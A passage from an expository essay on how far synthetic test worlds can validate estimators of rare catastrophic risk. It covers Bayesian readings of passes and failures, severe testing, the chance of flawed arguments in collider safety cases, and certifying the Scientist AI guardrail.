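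The hot-weather plant would be a test of this kind if the designers had been told only about sudden common causes. Their estimate would be 17 times too high, but the log would also contain evidence that the model is wrong. Over a million days, exactly two safeguards would be down together on about 577 days, while the fitted model predicts about 291. All three would be down on about six days, while the model predicts about 101. A good estimator should detect both mismatches and allow for other explanations. In a 10,000-day log, double failures would occur on about six days against a predicted three, a difference that could easily be chance. The test can therefore distinguish an estimator that fails to use clear evidence against its model from one that had no such evidence.

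The related benchmark *PHYSGYM* (Chen, Piękos and colleagues, 2025) turns 97 physics problems into simulated experiments. An AI system has a limited number of experiments in which to find the equation that connects the inputs to the output. In each experiment, it chooses the input values and observes the output. The benchmark can present each problem at four levels of detail. The first gives a full description of the situation. The second removes that description, the third also removes the explanations of the variables, and the fourth also replaces the variables' names with meaningless labels.

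The physics is the same at every level, so a drop in performance shows how much the system relied on clues in the text. A system that reads about a pendulum and sees a variable called "length" may recall the formula, but with anonymous variables it has to experiment. However, Chen and colleagues withhold only information about the mechanisms. All 97 problems still have solutions that follow from established physics, so even at the fourth level a system can expect a familiar kind of equation.

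The simulated world with ten invisible particles is closer to a test with an unexpected mechanism. But hidden matter is a well-known idea in astronomy, and the language models that failed there still overlooked it. That makes it harder to trust them with a mechanism nobody has thought of.

The withheld families may also appear in a language-model estimator's training data, and someone has to imagine each family before writing it. The tests can therefore measure how an estimator handles hazards that are new to it, but they include only hazards that people have already thought of. Before its discovery, the ozone hole would have been missing from both the training worlds and the test worlds.

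### Can varied worlds teach caution?

Practice with known hazards might still help with unknown ones. An estimator trained on thousands of very different worlds might learn that records often look quiet until something new happens. It could also learn how often the visible mechanisms fail to account for all the risk, and set aside some probability for the remainder without having to guess the missing mechanism.

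Suppose that in 5% of the training worlds, a mechanism that leaves no trace in the log causes a disaster with a probability of one in 10,000 per day. Proper scoring rewards the estimator for taking this into account, so no programmer has to write in an allowance for it. After 10,000 quiet days, the chance that such a mechanism exists falls from 5% to about 1.9%, so the estimator should add about $1.9 \times 10^{-6}$ to the daily risk from the mechanisms that do appear in the log. For a plant with three independent safeguards, the estimate would rise from one in a million to almost three in a million.

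The weak point is the 5%, because the builder chose it and nobody knows the corresponding figure for the real world. If the builder had put the hidden mechanism in 0.5% of the training worlds, the estimator would add about $1.8 \times 10^{-7}$ to its estimate after the same quiet log. With 50%, it would add about $2.7 \times 10^{-5}$, almost 150 times as much. Each estimator would be well calibrated in its own training worlds, so training can make an estimator's caution consistent but can't establish how much caution is right for the real world.

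Frigg and colleagues raise a deeper version of this problem when they consider whether averaging over many models would have saved the casino. They argue that nobody has defined the class of all possible models, and that even if someone did, there would be no obvious way to decide how to weight each one. The models people can imagine may also not include the true one. The same objections apply to a large collection of training worlds, because its builder has to decide which worlds to include and how often.

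A varied benchmark can also fail to vary the property that matters. Reisach and colleagues' simulations were broad by ordinary standards, covering graphs with 10, 30 and 50 variables, different patterns of arrows, and three types of noise, but variance increased from cause to effect in every setting. An estimator trained on all of them could have learned to sort by variance and would have failed on the protein data. Similarly, if the same few lines of code generated every hidden mechanism in the training worlds, an estimator could learn to recognize the code's side effects and become cautious only when they were present.

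Osband and colleagues report that their findings about which methods predict several labels well together carried over from random neural networks to popular machine-learning datasets. But those findings are about how methods compare on common outcomes, and such comparisons may transfer more easily than accuracy in estimating the absolute size of a tiny probability.

An estimator's caution also has to be selective, because adding the same allowance to every action doesn't help a guardrail choose between them. If the guardrail's limit is one in 100,000, an allowance of $2.7 \times 10^{-5}$ would block every action, including safe ones. The estimator has to learn which situations are likely to hide a danger, for example because they differ from anything in the record. Tests with withheld mechanisms could show whether it has learned this, but only for the families of mechanisms that the tester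 thought of.

### Real records and the people who keep them

Synthetic logs are usually cleaner than real ones, and testers who remember measurement error can still simulate it incorrectly. *Adding Noise to Synthetic Data* warns against the common mistake of attaching error bars to simulated data but leaving the data themselves exact. This can make results worse, even though it may seem to make the test easier. The warning concerns Occam's inversion, a method that finds the smoothest explanation that fits the data to within the stated errors. If the data are exact, the true explanation fits perfectly, but the method rejects it for a smoother one that is wrong by about the size of the error bars.

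For rare events, the effect of a recording error depends on what is recorded wrongly. The plant with three independent safeguards has a true disaster rate of one in a million per day. If each safeguard is wrongly logged as down on one extra day in a thousand, its apparent failure rate rises from 1% to 1.1%, and multiplying the three rates gives an estimate only a third too high. But if a false disaster is logged once in 10,000 days, an estimator that counts disasters will be about a hundred times too high, because almost every disaster in its data will be a clerical error. A builder can add both kinds of error to a synthetic log, but needs real evidence to decide how common they should be.

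Real records can also omit the days when safeguards failed together. Suppose the corrupted update that disables all three safeguards also stops the program that writes the log. The remaining entries will look exactly like those from a plant with independent safeguards, however many years they cover. A tester can simulate this by deleting the same days from a synthetic log. An estimator might then learn to treat gaps as a warning sign, but this won't help with a real log if someone has closed up the gaps while tidying the file.

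People also react to forecasts, which simulators normally don't model. Suppose a plant's daily disaster risk is one in 10,000 without special inspections and one in a million with them, and its operators order inspections whenever the forecast is above one in 100,000. If the forecast is one in 10,000, they inspect the plant and the risk falls to one in a million, which makes the forecast a hundred times too high. If the forecast is one in a million, they skip the inspections and the forecast is a hundred times too low. No forecast can be correct, because any forecast above the operators' limit is too high and any other forecast is too low.

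The estimator can avoid this problem by giving two probabilities, one for a plant with inspections and one for a plant without, each of which has a correct value. The proposed guardrail for Scientist AI similarly compares the probability of harm if an answer goes out with the probability if it doesn't. A builder can test such conditional estimates by adding simulated operators to the world, but has to invent rules for how they behave. Real operators may respond in ways that the two conditions don't cover. If they hear that inspected plants are a hundred times safer, they may start to rush the inspections, and the figure of one in a million will no longer hold.

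## What a pass and a failure each establish

A synthetic test can't show directly that a method works on real catastrophes, but its result can make this more or less likely. Suppose a tester thinks there is a 30% chance that a method is reliable on real catastrophes. A reliable method would pass the test 95% of the time, and an unreliable one would pass 60% of the time. By Bayes' rule, a pass raises the probability that the method is reliable to

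$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.95}{0.3 \times 0.95 + 0.7 \times 0.6} \approx 0.40.$$

A failure lowers the probability that the method is reliable to about 5%. A failure is stronger evidence than a pass because an unreliable method is eight times as likely to fail as a reliable one, while a reliable method is only 1.6 times as likely to pass as an unreliable one.

These numbers are invented, and the value of a pass depends heavily on the 60%:

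| Chance that an unreliable method passes | Probability of reliability after a pass | Probability of reliability after a failure |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 95% | 30% | 30% |
| 80% | 34% | 10% |
| 60% | 40% | 5% |
| 30% | 58% | 3% |
| 10% | 80% | 2% |
| 1% | 98% | 2% |

A tester can roughly estimate how often faulty methods pass by entering methods with deliberate faults, such as an estimator that ignores common causes or one that always answers "one in a million". If 12 of 20 pass, the rate is around 60%. It may be higher for faults the tester didn't think to plant.

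### More worlds of the same kind

Test worlds from the same family don't give independent evidence. If they did, passing ten worlds with evidence of this strength would raise the probability that a method is reliable from 30% to 98%. But suppose 55% of unreliable methods have a fault that no world in the family can expose. Even if reliable methods always passed, no number of passes within the family could raise the probability above 44%. If the method then passed in a different kind of world, where only 30% of the remaining unreliable methods would pass, the probability would rise to 71%.

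Engineers can have the same trouble with repeated reviews. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (Johnson, 2017) describes a magnet that exploded during a 2007 test at the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at CERN near Geneva. The designers had overlooked a simple balance of forces, and four engineering reviews did not catch the error.

### Severe tests

In *Severe Testing* (2025), the philosopher Deborah Mayo sets two conditions for data to support a claim. The data must agree with the claim, and the claim must have had a high probability of doing worse on the test if it were false. In the example, an unreliable method had only a 40% chance of failing, so a pass does not meet the second condition.

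A claim can pass a severe test and still be improbable. Suppose one method in 1,000 is reliable, reliable methods always pass, and unreliable methods pass 1% of the time. The test is then severe, but a method that passes has only a 9% chance of being reliable. Someone deciding whether to install a guardrail needs that probability, but calculating it requires a prior, and there is no track record of methods on real catastrophes from which to estimate one. Mayo's approach measures how thoroughly a test has probed a claim, usually without a prior, though it still requires an estimate of how often faulty methods pass.

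Mayo mainly criticizes the Bayes factor, which compares how probable the observed data are under two hypotheses. Suppose a developer tries 20 versions of a faulty method, each with an independent 10% chance of passing, and reports only a version that passes. The chance that at least one passes is 88%, yet a Bayes factor calculated from the reported run alone would still favor reliability by 9.5 to 1. A Bayesian who knew about the other attempts would count their failures too, so both Mayo's approach and the Bayesian one require developers to report every attempt.

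Rubin (2025) argues that a test's severity becomes unknown if its rules allow unplanned changes, even ones meant to improve the test, because nobody knows how much those changes raise the error rate. Dropping an odd-looking world after seeing the estimates is one such change.

A claim can also beat a rival without being well supported. In an example Mayo discusses, one white swan refutes "all swans are black" and so gives "90% of swans are white" an infinite advantage over it. But the swan is little evidence of whether the figure is 90% or 30%. Similarly, the best method in Wu and Hilton's comparison still made large errors on the four-layer language model.

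### What a pass supports

Mayo (2010), in *Learning from Error*, argues that an account of testing should help researchers tell which parts of a theory the evidence supports, so they know what they can safely use in new areas. Likewise, a pass in a synthetic world supports some claims much better than others.

A pass can be strong evidence that the code works. If an estimator comes within 10% of the exact answer in 100 varied synthetic worlds, its code is unlikely to contain a bug that often doubles the result. A pass can also show that the computation is accurate, if the test includes probabilities as small as those the estimator will face in use. Rounding, for example, may do no harm at $10^{-6}$ but turn $10^{-18}$ into zero.

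A pass can also show that the method succeeds on a stated class of worlds with a stated kind of data. If the method succeeds in all 300 worlds that the tester draws at random from the class, the $3/N$ formula gives a 95% upper bound of 1% on its failure rate. Lowering the bound to one in a million takes about three million worlds, which is practical for small simulated plants. But the bound applies only to that class and that kind of data. A method that passed with dated logs might fail with only yearly totals.

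The same pass is much weaker evidence that the method is reliable on real catastrophes, because a method that overlooks a hazard would pass just as easily if none of the test worlds included that hazard.

### When to excuse a failure

A single failure refutes the claim that a method works in every world of a class, if the reference probability is correct and the data supported a better answer. It counts against the method's reliability in the real world only if a similar failure could happen there.

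Suppose a simulated plant floods only on days whose number in the log is a perfect square above 10,000. An estimator's failure to detect this rule is not worrying, because real pump failures do not follow such a rule. Failure in a world like Utopia may also be excusable if the method relies on real-world knowledge that does not apply there. Multiplying failure rates without checking for a common cause is harder to excuse, since real safeguards often share power supplies and software.

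Excusing a failure because the test was unrealistic also weakens the evidence from a pass. If the test world is so strange that reliable methods fail 30% of the time, a failure might lower the probability that a method is reliable only from 30% to 24%, and a pass would raise it only to 33%. Developers who call a test unrealistic after failing it should therefore give little weight to passing it. Agreeing on acceptable excuses beforehand makes this easier to enforce.

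### The chance that the calculation is flawed

A method that has passed its tests can still produce a wrong number in a particular case. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that a calculated risk is only the probability of catastrophe if the argument behind the calculation is sound. If $r$ is the calculated risk, $f$ is the chance that the argument is flawed and $s$ is the risk if it is, the full probability of catastrophe is

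$$(1-f)\,r + f s.$$

Suppose a report calculates a risk of $10^{-9}$. There is a one-in-a-thousand chance that its argument is flawed, and in that case the risk is also one in a thousand. The total is

$$0.999 \times 10^{-9} + 10^{-3} \times 10^{-3} \approx 10^{-6},$$

a thousand times the report's figure. Almost all of this risk comes from the possibility of a flaw. The same adjustment would barely change a calculated risk of 10%.

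Ord and colleagues argue that a one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw is plausible. They cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers if all received the scrutiny given to those in top journals. They also cite dosing errors in 1–2% of hospital drug administrations, and a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* in which about 11% of statistical results contained errors. None of these figures comes from risk assessments, and many of the statistical errors were slips in rounding or copying, which would rarely change a risk by a factor of a thousand.

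The more steps an argument has, the more likely it is that at least one is wrong. One safety analysis of the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider put the risk of producing a particle that could destroy the Earth below $2 \times 10^{-9}$ per year. Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in the argument. If each had a one-in-10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) discusses the same problem in safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. If a case needs 100 independent claims and each is 99% certain, the chance that all are true is 37%. According to the paper, some ways of combining these doubts give only approximate or overly cautious results.

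Physicists have found mistakes in collider safety arguments. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) reports that one team changed its most cautious bound by a factor of ten, to one in 50,000, after a critic pointed out an error. The reasons for believing colliders could not create a dangerous black hole also changed. According to Johnson, physicists said in 1999 that no foreseeable collider would have enough energy to make one. In 2001, two teams showed that the LHC might. A 2003 report argued that any black holes would evaporate, but a prominent theorist questioned this the following year. A 2008 paper added evidence from the survival of white dwarf stars.

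A flawed argument can still have a true conclusion. In 2005, Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out that the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because nobody would be here to observe its destruction. The New York collider had already been running for five years, and its safety analysis ignored this effect. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for it and still put the annual risk below $10^{-12}$.

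### Which flaws a synthetic test can find

Ord and colleagues divide flaws into errors of calculation, model and theory. Synthetic tests are good at finding calculation errors, such as the mix-up between imperial and metric units that destroyed a Mars probe in 1999.

Tests can find a model error only if someone builds a synthetic world that exposes it. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test expected a yield of 4–8 megatons but got 15, because their model left out lithium-7's contribution. A simulation with the same omission would have confirmed their calculation, but a separate team building the simulation might have included lithium-7 and revealed the mistake.

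Tests in a synthetic world cannot detect errors in a theory that everyone shares, including the people who build the world. In the 19th century, Lord Kelvin used the Earth's heat to estimate that the planet was between 20 and 40 million years old. He did not know about radioactivity, which generates additional heat. If his contemporaries had built a synthetic Earth, they would have left out radioactivity too, and his method might have recovered that Earth's age perfectly.

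The next table divides the one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw among the three types. The numbers are again invented:

| Type of flaw | Chance before testing | Share that tests would catch | Chance after a pass |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Calculation | 6 in 10,000 | 99% | 0.06 in 10,000 |
| Model | 3 in 10,000 | One-third | 2 in 10,000 |
| Theory | 1 in 10,000 | None | 1 in 10,000 |
| Total | 10 in 10,000 | – | 3.06 in 10,000 |

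If the risk given a flaw stays at one in a thousand, passing the tests lowers the overall risk from $10^{-6}$ to about $3 \times 10^{-7}$. This reduction is useful, but the risk is still about 300 times the calculated one. The remaining flaws may also be more dangerous, because overlooking a hazard makes an estimate too low, whereas a coding error can make it too high or too low.

Ord and colleagues recommend checks that can reveal more than a synthetic test. One is to see whether the method also predicts the right number of smaller, more common accidents in the real world. Another is to find an independent argument for the same conclusion. If two arguments each have an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million, and the total risk in the example falls to about $2 \times 10^{-9}$. But if both rest on the same theory, and that theory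 has a one-in-10,000 chance of being wrong, the total risk is at least $10^{-7}$.

### Replies to the argument

Ord and colleagues argue that a flaw in a calculation of extremely low risk is more likely to mean that the true risk is higher than that it is lower, because almost any other value is higher. *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* adds that someone who discovers a flaw should return toward the estimate they would have made without the argument. If they have 99% confidence in an argument, it can lower their estimate by at most a factor of about 100. Lotteries are an exception. A person with one of a billion tickets should put their chance of winning at one in a billion even if they may have misunderstood the draw, because a mistake is no more likely to favor them than anyone else.

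The answer therefore depends on the risk if the argument is flawed, which Ord and colleagues concede is very hard to estimate. For the LHC, they imagine a limit of 1,000 expected deaths and a one-in-10,000 chance that the safety argument is flawed. With a world population of 6.5 billion, the risk if the argument is flawed would have to be below 0.15% to stay within that limit. They say that such a low figure needs its own justification, but they do not show that the true figure is higher.

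*Advancing Certainty* objects to this kind of general doubt. It argues that people need specific reasons to think a model is wrong, and that scientists should find and remove the causes of past errors, as programmers debug code. Past failures then become weaker evidence against current predictions. Synthetic tests support this reply for the faults they can detect, since a method that passes deserves more confidence than an untested one. The reply is less persuasive for faults like Kelvin's, which nobody could have fixed before the discovery of radioactivity.

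Critics of the argument also point to the real-world record. The journalist Ronald Bailey, quoted in America's Future's *Why the world won't end, part 8*, noted that natural high-energy collisions have happened trillions of times without disaster, and cited Tegmark and Bostrom's one-in-a-trillion bound. This record is stronger evidence than a simulation, but using it requires assumptions about how natural collisions compare with those in a collider. For example, a black hole from a natural collision might fly straight through the Earth, while one from a collider might stay.

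Another objection is that the argument would forbid everything, because nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. Ord and colleagues answer that without a plausible mechanism, *not* dropping the pencil seems equally likely to end it, so the risks cancel. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that the objection is irrelevant to current AI because the claimed probabilities of disaster are far from tiny. The objection may still matter for a guardrail that judges individual answers. Suppose releasing an answer raises the calculated risk from $10^{-9}$ to $10^{-8}$. If the possibility of a flaw adds $10^{-6}$ to both figures, they become almost equal, and the tenfold increase would barely affect a guardrail that compares them.

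Ord and colleagues also apply the argument to their own paper. Even if there were a 90% chance that they were wrong and people should accept calculated risks at face value, the estimate in their example would still be about $10^{-7}$, a hundred times the report's figure.

In *Small Theories and Large Risks*, Ćirković (2012) considers improbable theories that predict a catastrophe with high probability. He finds no simple method for handling such theories when scientists cannot reject them outright. A synthetic test can check whether an estimator gives an improbable theory the correct weight under a stated prior, but not whether that prior suits the real world.

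### Refuting and certifying

A key assumption of Bengio and colleagues' safety argument for Scientist AI is that dangerous Predictors make up only a tiny share of those with a similar training loss, the measure of error that training reduces. Researchers could test this by training many Predictors from different random starting points and searching for dangerous ones. According to Bengio and colleagues, finding many with a similar loss would refute the assumption, but finding none would not confirm it. They say certification would require a structural argument or carefully calibrated sampling.

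In Bengio and colleagues' example of a mental-health chatbot, a Predictor might have to misjudge 100 critical moments for each of 100 users to cause them all severe harm. If 1% of Predictors made any given mistake and the mistakes were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be $10^{-20{,}000}$. This is only an illustration, and their theorem does not assume independence. Testing three million randomly chosen Predictors without finding a dangerous one would lower the upper bound on the share of dangerous Predictors only to one in a million.

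The remark about Predictors applies only partly to tests in synthetic worlds. Testers can certify a program if the world is small enough to check completely, as Aguilar Martín did with tic-tac-toe. In a larger class of worlds, testers can use random sampling to put a statistical limit on the failure rate. But nobody can list all real hazards or draw a random sample of them, so these methods cannot certify an estimator for real catastrophes.

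An estimator's failure is also a less direct refutation. It counts against using the estimator in a real plant only if that plant could contain a hazard similar to the one in the synthetic plant, whereas finding many dangerous Predictors would directly contradict Bengio and colleagues' assumption.
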